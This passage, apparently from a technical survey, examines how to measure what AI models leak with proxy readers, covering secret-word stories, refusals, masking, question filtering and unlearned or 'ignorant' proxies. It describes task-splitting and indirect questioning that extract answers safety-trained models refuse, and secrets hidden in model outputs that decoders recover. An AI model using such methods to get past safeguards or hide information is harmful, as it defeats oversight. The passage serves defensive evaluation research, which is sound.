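The percentages are less precise than 420 trials each would suggest, because those trials reuse only 15 stories per writer, one for each secret word. The significance tests treat the trials as independent, so they overstate the certainty. The comparison between readers is more reliable, because an unusually revealing story raises the accuracy of both. The results also depend heavily on the choice of words. When Holtzman and West switched to 15 randomly sampled nouns, Opus's accuracy on its own stories fell from 78% to 63%.

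### Why accuracy below 50% reveals a signal

GPT-5.4 picked the right story only 42% of the time when it read its own work. A reader that finds no signal should be right about half the time, so a reader that scores consistently below that has to be responding to something in the stories that varies with the secret. Anyone who knew this could reverse GPT-5.4's choices and be right 58% of the time.

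The effect is much larger when the writer tries harder to hide the secret. Holtzman and West told models to avoid any theme or image that someone could associate with it. When the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives too fast, so a reader looking for the more patient story will pick the other one. GPT-5.4's accuracy on its own stories fell to 9%, so reversing its choices would give 91%, which is higher than any figure in the table above.

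Holtzman and West then told the reader to look for topics the writer seemed to be avoiding. The next table compares this with reversing the original choices. Each model again reads its own stories.

| Model | Original choices | Original choices reversed | Told to look for avoided topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 91% | 43% |
| Opus 4.6 | 25% | 75% | 60% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 74% | 34% |
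| Llama 4 | 27% | 73% | 39% |
| Grok 4 | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48% | 53% | 48% |

Holtzman and West write that the new instruction partly corrected Opus and had little effect on the other models, but in their figures Grok 4 improved even more than Opus. GPT-5.4's rise from 9% to 43% is mostly a loss of signal, since 43% is much closer to blind guessing. The instruction did not work noticeably better than reversal for any of the six models.

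To use reversal, the reader has to know when a proxy's guesses should be reversed. As with choosing among proxies, the tester has to decide this on a separate set of stories, because picking the higher accuracy afterwards would never give less than 50%, even if the proxy guessed at random. Reversal is also much less useful with more than two options. If a proxy always picks the wrong city out of four, a reader who knows this can rule out one city, which only raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 33%.

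The same thing can happen with ordinary documents. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) edited short medical case descriptions by swapping words that reveal the patient's sex, such as "he" for "she" and "wife" for "husband". A model that read the edited text gave the patient's true sex an average probability of 25%, which rose to 77% once the team explained the swap. Their leakage score counts only increases in confidence in the truth, so before the explanation, the swapped text scored as more private than text edited by any other method they tried, including blanking the words out. IIL has a similar weakness, because a confident mistake scores close to zero.

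A proxy that is asked to name the secret can miss this kind of leakage almost completely. When Holtzman and West gave readers up to 20 guesses at the exact word, they named it in 45 of 210 trials with ordinary secrecy instructions, and in only 2 of 210 when the writer was actively avoiding the theme. These low rates aren't evidence that the stories contain no trace of the word. They may still be the result that matters for many secrets, since an adversary who can match a word to a story still needs to think of the word.

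### Do small models leak less, or read worse?

Holtzman and West also compared models of different sizes within two families. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion reached 84%. Gemma 3 scored 59% at 4 billion parameters and 83% to 84% at 12 and 27 billion. They conclude that leakage increases with size and suggest that larger models attend better to the secret and write more varied stories.

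Both explanations concern the writer, but the reader changed too, because each model read its own stories by default. Holtzman and West report no outside reader for this comparison. A score near 50% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama could mean that its stories hold no trace of the secret, or that a model of that size can't detect the trace. Having Opus read the small models' stories would do much to settle this and would cost little to run.

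Some evidence suggests that the difference is partly real. Sonnet is widely thought to be smaller than Opus, and its stories leaked less whether Opus or DeepSeek read them. Fairoze and colleagues hid random digits in models' instructions and trained decoders from the same small base models for each target, so the decoders were roughly equal in ability. The decoders never beat chance on GPT-5.4 nano with secrets of four digits or more. However, they recovered a good deal from most of the larger models and from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, another lightweight model, so size is at best a rough guide.

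A tester can check a reader by giving it an easy case. When Holtzman and West gave models the word without asking them to keep it secret, four of the five main models matched their own stories 97% to 100% of the time. GPT-5.4 was one of the four, so its 42% can't come from a general inability to do the task. If a small model failed even this version, it would probably be too weak a reader, though it might instead have ignored the word when writing its stories.

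Sometimes a proxy scores at chance because no reader could do better. Holtzman and West also asked for short jokes, and Opus wrote the same one about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. If two outputs are identical, their text can't reveal which secret goes with which output, so a score of 50% on those pairs correctly indicates no leakage.

### When the proxy refuses

An older experiment, in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), shows how refusals can make a proxy look incapable. A frontier model wrote a harmless program, a weaker model then altered it for a harmful purpose, and GPT-4 judged whether the result worked. This task differs from answering a forbidden question, but in both cases the weaker model has to use the stronger one's harmless output.

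With Claude 3 Opus as the frontier model, the success rate was 4% when the weak model was Llama 2 13B and 43% when it was Llama 2 70B. Jones and colleagues also tested each weak model without Opus, first with a single request and then by having it do both steps. The second baseline shows how much of the gain comes from splitting up the task and how much from the frontier model.

| Weaker model | Alone, one request | Alone, both steps | With Claude 3 Opus | Refused when paired with Opus |
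|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10% | 45% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4% | 84% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 3% | 43% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 17% | 50% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 16% | 31% | 0% |

Success does not rise steadily with capability. Mistral 7B beat both Mixtral and Llama 2 70B, which are much larger, and Llama 2 7B beat Llama 2 13B. Refusals explain much of the irregularity among the Llama models. When refusals are excluded, the three Llama models succeed about 18%, 25% and 43% of the time, in order of size. These adjusted rates are rough, because a model may refuse harder tasks more often. Still, most of the jump in raw success rate from 4% to 43% comes from a difference in how often the models refuse.

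Refusals also distort the baselines. Llama 2 13B refused 97% of the single requests, so its score of zero is almost no evidence about its ability. Llama 2 70B's baseline is more informative, because the model refused only 3% of the time when it did both steps alone and still succeeded in only 3% of cases. Its low baseline therefore reflects a lack of ability, and Opus did help.

A tester who can't avoid refusals has to decide how to score them. Suppose a proxy refuses 40% of the questions after reading the pool and improves by 20 points on the rest. Dropping the refusals gives a gain of 20 points, while scoring them as no change from the prior gives 12. This choice can change a study's conclusions. Duong and colleagues used a reasoning model that sometimes declined to answer, and whether one editing method was measurably more private than another depended on how they scored those refusals.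 They recommend stating the scoring rule and reporting the results both ways.

### Better questions against the same target

Fixed pools can't show what the proxy would have learned by asking different questions. Brown and colleagues, whose benchmark measures how much a strong model helps a weak one, improved the part of their proxy that writes the questions and ran it against the same targets. The same small model combined the answers, and its accuracy rose from 52% to 69% with o3 as the target and from 45% to 51% with GPT-5. The earlier proxy had therefore missed information that these targets would reveal in response to better questions.

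The rise for o3 far exceeds the reported margins of about 2 points on each figure, while the rise for GPT-5 is less certain. Accuracy barely changed with o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro as targets. One likely reason is that both already answered many of the forbidden questions directly, so there was less to gain from asking indirectly.

Brown and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from the new question-writer being a more capable model. When the original small model answered the questions instead of the strong target, the new question-writer brought no consistent improvement, and accuracy stayed around 30% with either one. The benefit therefore depended on the target's answers. However, the improved proxy also asked more questions, so we can't attribute the whole rise to better questions.

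Some low scores result from the target's refusals rather than a weak proxy. GPT-5 answered only about 48% of the indirect questions. A tester should record how many questions the target declined, because refusals and useless answers can produce the same score.

### Trained readers and prompted readers

Most leakage tests use a proxy that is prompted but not trained for the task. Swapping one such proxy for another does not always change the conclusions. In *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026), a proxy reads a research agent's web searches and tries to infer private facts about a company. The main evaluation used StepFun-3.5-Flash as both the proxy and the judge of its guesses. Gurung and colleagues report similar trends when they evaluated with Claude Opus 4.7 instead.

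Duong and colleagues compared pairs of edited texts using models from three families. Switching families changed 124 of 504 verdicts about which text leaked more. Only five of these changes reversed which text was leakier. In the other 119, the difference between the texts went from statistically clear to unclear, or the reverse.

A trained reader can detect leakage that a prompted one misses. Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of personal memories about a user, had it write routine messages, and tested whether a reader could tell which memories it had been given. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for this task and compared it with DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that was only prompted. The trained reader's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 32 percentage points, compared with 6 points for DeepSeek-R1.

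This comparison is somewhat unfair to the prompted reader. Its instructions were to look for memories that the text openly repeated, so it rarely flagged anything, while the trained reader had a false positive rate of about 32%. When Fairoze and colleagues set both to a false positive rate of 2.4%, the trained reader caught 14% of the memories and the prompted one caught 8%. The trained reader still has a clear advantage despite being a much smaller model, but the data cover only one user's profile. Instructions to look for subtle traces might have narrowed the gap.

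Trained attackers also differ in how much leakage they find. *Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)* (2026) compares several of them on three collections of text. Stronger attackers generally found more leakage. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, beat the older LSTM networks on all three collections, but the full ranking varied between collections.

The best decoder can depend on the target model. In another experiment, Fairoze and colleagues hid a single digit in a model's instructions and tried to recover it from replies to 178 real user requests, where chance is 10%. A decoder that counted digits in the replies was right 70% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 16% for Opus 4.6, which is not clearly above chance. A decoder that used sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) was right 12.5% of the time for Gemini and 62.5%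 for Opus. A tester who used only one of these decoders would find clear evidence of leakage in only one of the two models.

Giving a trained decoder more examples can show whether a low score comes from too little training. With two-digit secrets, Fairoze and colleagues' decoders stopped improving after about 200 to 400 training secrets on the leaky models. On GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, the decoders stayed at chance however many examples they received. Fairoze and colleagues conclude that these two models' replies carry too little information about the secret. That is plausible, but the flat curve only shows that more examples won't help this kind of decoder.

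## How does a proxy that already knows the answer hide leakage?

If a proxy can already answer the question, the measured gain is low even when the assistant leaks the answer. This is called masking. For example, if the proxy already has Ana's plane ticket, the travel assistant could name Lisbon outright and the measured gain would still be zero. Replacing a weak proxy with a more capable model can make masking more likely, because the more capable model also has more knowledge.

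The zero is correct for that proxy, since the assistant told it nothing new. But it is misleading if the tester applies it to Ana, who hasn't seen the ticket.

### The ceiling on the score

The cap on the IIL score follows from a little calculus. With the prior *p* fixed, the slope of *q* × ln(*q*/*p*) as the posterior *q* rises is

ln(*q*/*p*) + 1

This slope is negative until *q* reaches *p*/e, about 37% of the prior, and positive after that. The score therefore starts at zero, dips to −*p*/e, and then climbs until the proxy is certain of the right answer. At *q* = 1 it reaches

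highest IIL = 1 × ln(1/*p*) = −ln *p*

| Prior on the right option | Highest possible IIL | Lowest possible IIL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.39 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | −0.33 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.36 |

A proxy with a prior of 0.97 can gain at most 0.03 on a question but can lose up to 0.97. If a confusing reply lowers its belief from 0.97 to 0.90, it scores −0.07, which more than cancels the largest possible gains on two other questions with the same prior.

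A proxy that already knows many of the answers can severely underestimate average leakage. If a target completely gives away the answers to 100 four-option questions, a good reader who starts with no idea measures an average leakage of 1.39 nats. A proxy that starts with 97% confidence in the correct answer on 80 questions and 25% on the other 20 measures only 0.30 nats, even if it ends up certain of every answer. An uninformed reader would get the same average from a target that gave away just 22 of the answers.

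Accuracy has a ceiling too, because a proxy that starts at 73% can improve by at most 27 points. The share of wrong answers that the proxy corrects has no such ceiling, but it leaves out every question the proxy got right at the start. If a proxy initially answers 90% of 126 questions correctly, that share is calculated from about 13 questions.

### Questions that weak models get wrong

Brown and colleagues designed their benchmark, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, for an adversary who doesn't know the answer. Each question had to pass three filters:

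- Strong helpful-only models can answer it, which is evidence that it has a right answer and that the answer key is correct.
- Safety-trained models consistently refuse it. Otherwise the adversary could simply ask.
- Weak models get it wrong, in at least four of five runs.

GPT-4.1 wrote 7,500 candidate biology questions in three rounds, starting from WMDP questions, and only 57 passed. Brown and colleagues then removed the seven that most resembled others, which left 50. They also tried difficult mathematics questions and the standard requests for testing jailbreaks, but none were both hard enough and consistently refused. Presumably models don't refuse hard mathematics, and the standard requests are too easy.

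The third filter works for the weak model that Brown and colleagues used in it, Qwen2.5-7B. It does much less for stronger proxies. Brown and colleagues tested several on the biology questions, with six indirect questions to the target each time:

| Proxy | Accuracy alone | With GPT-5's answers | Gain | With Gemini 2.5's answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 | 85% | 12 |
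| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 10 | 88% | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 34% | 71% | 37 | 81% | 47 |

GPT-5 leaks these answers, since Qwen2.5-72B gained 10 points from it and the 7-billion-parameter proxy gained as well. A tester who ran only Qwen3 against GPT-5 might wrongly conclude that it doesn't leak them.

The ceiling alone doesn't explain why Qwen3 gained nothing from GPT-5's answers, since it had 27 points of room and gained 12 from Gemini's. Perhaps GPT-5 revealed least on the questions Qwen3 couldn't answer, or perhaps the zero is partly noise. Its reported margin is 6 points, so a true gain of 10 wouldn't be very surprising. The average would also stay the same if the pool corrected some answers and spoiled as many others.

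The gains from GPT-5 range from 0 to 37 points, but the final accuracies all lie between 71% and 78%. Most of the variation in the gains therefore comes from differences in the proxies' starting accuracy. Llama has the largest gain and the lowest final accuracy.

One possible adjustment is to divide a proxy's gain by the largest gain it could have made. With Gemini as the target, Qwen3 gained 12 of a possible 27 points, or 44%, and Qwen2.5-72B gained 20 of 32, or about 63%. This reduces the ratio between the two proxies' gains from about 1.7 to 1.4. But it assumes that as much leaks about the questions a proxy can't already answer as about those it can, and the answers it doesn't know may well be harder to piece together.

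### Is Llama's gain leakage?

Brown and colleagues note that refusals lowered Llama's baseline, so some of its apparent 37-point improvement came from the model becoming more willing to answer.

How much of the gain came from the target's answers depends on how often Llama refused when it worked alone. If it refused half the questions, and those were no harder than the others, its 34% overall means it got 68% right on the questions it did answer. Its ability would then have risen by only about 3 points, and the other 34 points of the gain would come from answering questions it had previously refused. If it refused a quarter, its accuracy on the questions it answered would be about 45%, and the target's answers would have to explain about 26 points. After reading the pool, it can't have refused more than 29% of the questions, because it got 71% right.

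Llama may have been able to answer all along but done so only when the task looked like combining a set of notes. A gain that comes from fewer refusals is not leakage. A person who wants the answer doesn't refuse to think about it, so the fair baseline is a helpful-only version of the same model, which would start higher and probably gain less. Kimi K2, another strong open model in the experiment, has the same problem.

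Refusals and masking can also occur together. A proxy that already knows the answer shows no gain if it refuses both before and after seeing the pool, but a large gain if it refuses only before. Neither result is evidence about the target, so a tester needs the refusal counts from both stages.

### Dropping the questions a proxy knows

The usual remedy for masking is to discard questions that the proxy can already answer. Glukhov and colleagues did this with entropy, a measure of how widely the proxy spreads its belief over the options:

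*H* = − sum over options of *p*ᵢ × log₂ *p*ᵢ

With four options, *H* ranges from 0, when the proxy is certain, to 2, when it has no preference. They kept only questions with *H* above 0.25, which limited the proxy's probability on any one option to about 97%.

The cut-off removes the worst cases of masking but leaves many milder ones. For example, a proxy that puts 90% probability on the right option and splits the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.63, so the question stays in, even though its IIL can't exceed 0.11.

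The entropy filter also removes questions on which the proxy is confidently wrong, because entropy doesn't depend on which option is right. If the proxy puts 98% on Cairo and under 1% on Lisbon, the correct answer, the filter drops the question just as it would if the proxy had put 98% on Lisbon. There is a case for dropping such questions, since a badly mistaken prior can make the measured gain larger than the total information in the replies. But a person can be confidently wrong too, and a target that corrects the mistake has leaked something. The filter also depends on each proxy's own beliefs, so the three proxies in the experiment could be scored on different questions, which makes their scores even harder to compare.

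Glukhov and colleagues found that the less sure the proxy was at the start, as measured by its entropy, the less it tended to gain. A proxy that knows something about a subject may be better at using the target's answers, so selecting cases where the proxy is ignorant could also exclude those where it is most competent. The scoring could also explain the result, because a proxy that leans towards a wrong option has low entropy and a very high maximum score, while one that spreads its belief evenly can't score above 1.39.

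Brown and colleagues' rule selects questions by whether the models answer them correctly, so it keeps questions that the weak model gets wrong with confidence. But it ties the questions to one level of ability. When they used a weak model with half a billion parameters instead of 7 billion, they got a separate, easier set of 126 questions. Building a set for a frontier proxy is harder, because it would need questions that the proxy gets wrong and some stronger helpful-only model gets right. Such questions run out as the proxy approaches the best available model.

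### What the filter leaves behind

A filtered set of questions can't support a claim such as "this model leaks 15% of forbidden answers", because the model might leak answers to the removed questions at a different rate.

Keeping only the questions a proxy gets wrong also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and the proxy knows 90% of the subject. The filter then keeps about 98 sound questions and nearly all of the 20 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 2% to about one in six. On the faulty questions, an honest target can only move a good reader away from the marked answer, so leakage is counted as failure.

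Faulty questions can change scores a lot. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for frontier models, and compared eight models on the old and new versions. Average accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on items where the original question or answer key had been wrong. Brown and colleagues require that strong models can answer each question, which gives some protection, although strong models can share a mistake.

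Filtering questions with one model can also make the set harder for related models. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, contains some questions that were kept after removing those one version of GPT-3 got right, and others written later without that filter. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that related GPT-3 models did significantly better on the unfiltered questions. In a leakage test, this effect would lower the prior of every proxy related to the filter model and leave it more room to improve. The GPT-3 version used for filtering is no longer available, so nobody can add more questions filtered in the same way. A tester who filters with an open model can keep a copy for later additions.

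The opposite bias is possible when a model helps decide which answers are right. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, used models from five families to select its questions and checked whether those families scored higher than other models. A similar check would be useful for Qwen3, which Brown and colleagues used both to help set the answer key and as a proxy. If Qwen3's answers helped shape the key, its 73% baseline may be too high, and some of the masking in the table would come from how the questions were made.

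### Regression to the mean

Any rule that selects questions the proxy gets wrong will also select some that it got wrong by chance. Suppose the filter keeps questions that the proxy gets wrong at least four times out of five. A four-option question where the proxy only guesses has a 63% chance of passing. On the guessed questions that pass, the proxy will have been right in 12.5% of the filtering runs, but it will be right 25% of the time when the tester asks again, so its accuracy doubles even if the target has said nothing.

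The problem is worse when the proxy knows most of the candidate questions. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, and the proxy has a 70% chance of answering each of 900 correctly and guesses at the other 100. About 28 of the 900 will pass the filter by chance, along with about 63 of the 100 it guesses at. Nearly a third of the surviving questions are ones the proxy usually gets right. Its accuracy on the surviving questions was 14% during filtering, but it will be 39% in a fresh test.

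Brown and colleagues' results may show this effect. For a question to pass the filter, Qwen2.5-7B could get it right in at most one of five runs, or 20%. Yet it scored around 30% when it later answered its own indirect questions. Breaking up the questions may have helped a little, but regression to the mean alone would produce a similar rise. With GPT-5's answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.3%, about 15 points above this fresh baseline. A tester who had used the filtering runs as the prior would have reported a gain of at least 25 points.

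The false gain disappears if the prior is measured again in new runs after filtering and only those measurements of the prior are used in the score. This takes little extra compute, but it doesn't remove questions that the proxy can already answer and that passed the filter by luck. More filtering runs would catch more of them.

Reading probabilities instead of sampling answers reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. A proxy's belief can shift with the wording of the instructions, so a question may pass an entropy cut-off because one prompt made the proxy look unsure. If the posterior comes from a different prompt, some of the proxy's confidence will return even if the pool contains no useful answers.

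### Test questions in the training data

A proxy may also know an answer because it has seen the test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found traces of memorisation in six frontier models for 72.5% of MMLU questions. Rewording the questions reduced accuracy by 7 points on average, and by nearly 20 in law and ethics. This evidence concerns MMLU, but the WMDP questions are also public, and a newer proxy is more likely to have seen them.

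Memorised questions can create a false trend. If a tester repeats the same public test every year with the latest open model as the proxy, the prior will rise and the gain will shrink. The targets will then seem to be getting safer even if they leak as much as before. Keeping an old proxy alongside the new one would expose this.

Discarding the suspicious questions is only a partial solution. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) tested a detector on a model deliberately trained on test questions. Even at a setting that wrongly discarded 10% of the unseen questions, the detector missed about 14% of the seen ones, and scores remained substantially inflated when the contamination was heavy. The remaining questions may also differ from the original test. Rewording the questions keeps a proxy from relying on familiar phrasing, but it will still know any facts it learned from the test.

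Keeping the questions private is a better defence. To prevent misuse, Brown and colleagues share theirs only on request, which should also help keep the questions out of training data.

### Answers that only remind the proxy

In the cases above, the proxy's prior knowledge makes the gain too small. It can also make the gain too large, if the proxy has stored the answer but can't produce it without a cue from the pool.

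Language models often seem to store facts that they fail to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as recalled if the model could answer four separate questions about it. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34%. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since storage requires only one success and recall requires four. Even so, a wrong answer from one of these models is poor evidence that it has not stored the fact.

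Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) showed in *Thinking to Recall* that related facts can help a model recall an answer it has stored. They let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason about factual questions, extracted the facts it mentioned, and deleted any statement that gave the answer away. With its reasoning switched off, the model did considerably better when given the remaining facts than when given meaningless text of similar length. For instance, the model at first gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. It correctly named Birendra when given a list of the earlier kings, but named the seventh king when given the meaningless text.

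Suppose a museum chatbot must not reveal the tenth king, and a visitor gets it to list the first nine. A proxy like this one would show a large gain, but a visitor who had never heard of Birendra would learn only that the tenth king was none of those nine. The list leaks the answer to someone who has half forgotten it and is nearly harmless for everyone else. The facts in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment came from the model itself, so another model's answers could have a smaller effect, but the pool in a leakage test is much the same kind of text.

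Filtering makes this worse because it keeps the questions that the proxy fails to answer, and in many of those cases the proxy has stored the answer but fails to recall it. Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to recall, and the share is higher for stronger models. A filtered set for such a proxy would consist largely of facts it has stored. Rare facts are especially likely to be stored but not recalled. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages but could recall only 63.3% of those without reasoning. This pattern may not hold for specialist knowledge that isn't on Wikipedia.

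Small proxies have an advantage here. A Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. When the smaller model gets a question wrong, it has probably not stored the answer, so there is less stored knowledge for the pool to trigger. However, the smaller model may also be too weak to combine the information in the pool.

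A tester can reduce the problem by making the proxy try harder to recall the answer before it sees the pool. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning-trained models had stored but couldn't recall directly, so a test that allows reasoning only after the proxy sees the pool will attribute facts the proxy recalled itself to the target. The instructions also matter. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested these models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and concluded that they don't make their best attempt at recall by default.

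Showing the answer options at both readings also helps. Calderon and colleagues found that most models struggled to produce an answer when a question reversed the order in which they had learned a fact, but had no such trouble picking it from a list. The options therefore bring out knowledge that the proxy would otherwise show only after seeing the pool. They also raise the prior, which reduces reminding but increases masking.

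The two errors can offset each other. Suppose a target's answers would let a careful newcomer work out 40 of 100 open-ended questions. A proxy that already recalls half of the 100 answers, spread evenly, can show a gain on only 20 of those 40. If the target's answers also help it recall 15 others, its total gain is 35 points, which is close to 40 only by accident. With a different proxy or set of questions, the same target could score 20 or 50.

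## Can a capable model be made not to know the answer?

The ideal proxy reads and reasons very well but doesn't know the fact the target is withholding. Such a model is hard to find because more capable models usually know more. A tester can try to separate ability from knowledge by telling a strong model to act ignorant, removing the knowledge from it, choosing a smaller or older model, or asking about something the model can't have learned.

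### Telling the model to act ignorant

Instructing the model is the easiest option, but it works badly. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared language models with Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 who had taken reading tests. They told six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader would, adding that the student might not always be right. The models scored 96% to 99%, while the pupils in the comparison group averaged 69%.

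Limiting what the model could see brought its results much closer to the pupils'. The model read the text, wrote down at most four facts, and then answered the questions from those facts alone. The table shows how far each model's average was from the pupils' average, in percentage points.

| Model | Told to imitate a pupil | Also limited to four facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.5 | 3.1 |
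| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.8 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1 | 9.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 26.9 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.7 | 12.9 |

Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, found a similar result with memory tests. Their models could repeat lists of 20 digits, while people managed about seven on average. Asking the models to imitate a person made no difference on this task, but a memory store with only four entries brought them much closer to human scores.

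These results apply only partly to a proxy. The pupils were limited by their reading skill, which a tester wants the proxy to keep, and the answers were in the text rather than in the model's memory. Still, the results show that a model told to perform below its ability often fails to do so.

Knowledge from training is harder to withhold from a model, because the tester can't take the text away. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models play survey respondents who rated obscure products and organisations from 1 to 7. Each real item had an invented twin with a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. When the instructions said that the respondent had never heard of a real item, two models were asked 96 questions each and never claimed to know it. Yet under the same instruction, five models rated real items with a good record 0.32 points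 above their twins on average.

For items with a bad record, the average difference was close to zero, but only because two opposite effects cancelled out. The models rated the real items 0.36 points below their twins when the question asked about a documented hazard, and 0.44 points above them when it asked about companies and civic organisations. Some of the difference may come from the names themselves, and Lee and colleagues had no comparison group of people who had never heard of the items. But a tester can't establish that the proxy doesn't know the answer by asking it.

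Suppose a proxy learned Ana's destination in training, and the tester tells it to act as if it hadn't. A reader who didn't know the destination would initially give Lisbon a 25% probability and might reach 90% after seeing the travel assistant's replies, for an IIL of 1.15. With the same posterior, the IIL would be 0.36 if the proxy suppressed too little and started at 60%, or 2.60 if it overcorrected and started at 5%. The posterior isn't reliable either, because the proxy has to estimate what a reader without that knowledge would conclude from the replies.

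The closest parallel to a proxy's prior comes from forecasting, where a model gives a probability for an event whose outcome the tester knows. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some of the events happened before the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the outcomes, and the rest happened afterwards. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the earlier events. The instruction closed only 48% of this gap.

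The remaining gap doesn't seem to come from easier questions. Li and colleagues scored forecasts by squared error, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on events that neither model could have seen.

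The instruction's effect also varied by subject. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for geopolitics, perhaps because the news covers elections and wars so heavily. A proxy could therefore suppress obscure facts fairly well but famous ones hardly at all, and the tester would have trouble telling whether it had suppressed a given fact.

The proxy's written reasoning is little help in detecting knowledge from after the cut-off. Li and colleagues found that models trained for reasoning had a larger remaining gap than other models (0.097 against 0.067), although 98.8% of their written reasoning made no reference to later events. The knowledge apparently still influenced the forecasts, so a tester could find nothing suspicious in a proxy's reasoning and still have a contaminated prior.

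Better prompts may help somewhat. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that prompted cut-offs showed potential but had clear limits. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tested two prompts based on recall, which consistently beat asking for a direct answer or for step-by-step reasoning. The improvement was largest when the fact to be ignored was only causally related to the question. This is encouraging because a proxy can often draw on facts that imply the forbidden answer, as well as on the answer itself, but it doesn't show that either prompt makes the model behave as if it were ignorant.

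In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested whether models playing a fictional character use information in the prompt that the character shouldn't have. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a character who speaks no Spanish is then asked what the mechanics said. Each scene had a second version with a different hidden fact, so Zhang could subtract how often models mentioned the right fact by chance. Across 11 open-weight models, characters used speech they couldn't understand 67 percentage points more often than this baseline, and speech they couldn't hear 72 points more often. Most of the models could correctly state what the character had perceived.

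Five of six proprietary models did far better, staying at or below 9 points in the main tests. So capable models can keep a character from repeating a fact, at least under some conditions. But not repeating a fact is easier than forming a belief without using it, and success can depend on trivial details. Changing only the layout of the scene description raised the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 62 points.

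Removing the hidden content from the prompt cut the open-weight models' average from 60.7 points to zero in Zhang's later scenes. If Ana's plane ticket is in the proxy's prompt, the tester should therefore delete it rather than ask the proxy to ignore it. A fact that the proxy learned in training is much harder to delete.

### Removing the knowledge

Unlearning a subject can also reduce a model's general knowledge. The unlearned target that Glukhov and colleagues tested scored 76% on general knowledge, down from 82%. It still scored 38% on hazardous knowledge, well above the 25% expected from guessing. They didn't try an unlearned model as the proxy.

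The six-point loss in general knowledge may also hide larger gaps. Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, generated questions to find such gaps both near the unlearned material and further away. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of the questions, although the original model could answer them. The method was designed to find failures, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary questions. But a proxy with gaps near the forbidden subject could fail to understand the clues it needs.

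Unlearned knowledge can also return. *Leak@k* shows that almost all existing unlearning methods look successful when the model always gives its most likely answer, but that the supposedly removed information reliably reappears under ordinary random sampling. This can distort leakage tests, because repeated sampling is one of the better ways to estimate the probability a proxy assigns to each answer. A tester who checks an unlearned proxy with one answer per question may conclude that the facts are gone, then see them in later samples and wrongly attribute them to the target.

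A more thorough approach is to keep the knowledge out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents about hazardous biology. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the main training set by dropping documents that contained at least two terms from a list. On questions where the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no overall loss in abilities unrelated to biology.

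The filtered models also did well on questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. O'Brien and colleagues treat this as a weakness, since a malicious user could supply the missing information. But a leakage test needs this behaviour, because the proxy has to start without the answer and then learn from what it reads.

They also tested circuit breaking, which trains an existing model to scramble its internal processing of a dangerous subject. These models often failed to answer even when given the passage. Such a model would be a poor proxy, because it could score badly even when the pool gave the answer away. Before using any model with knowledge removed, a tester should give it the same kind of open-book test.

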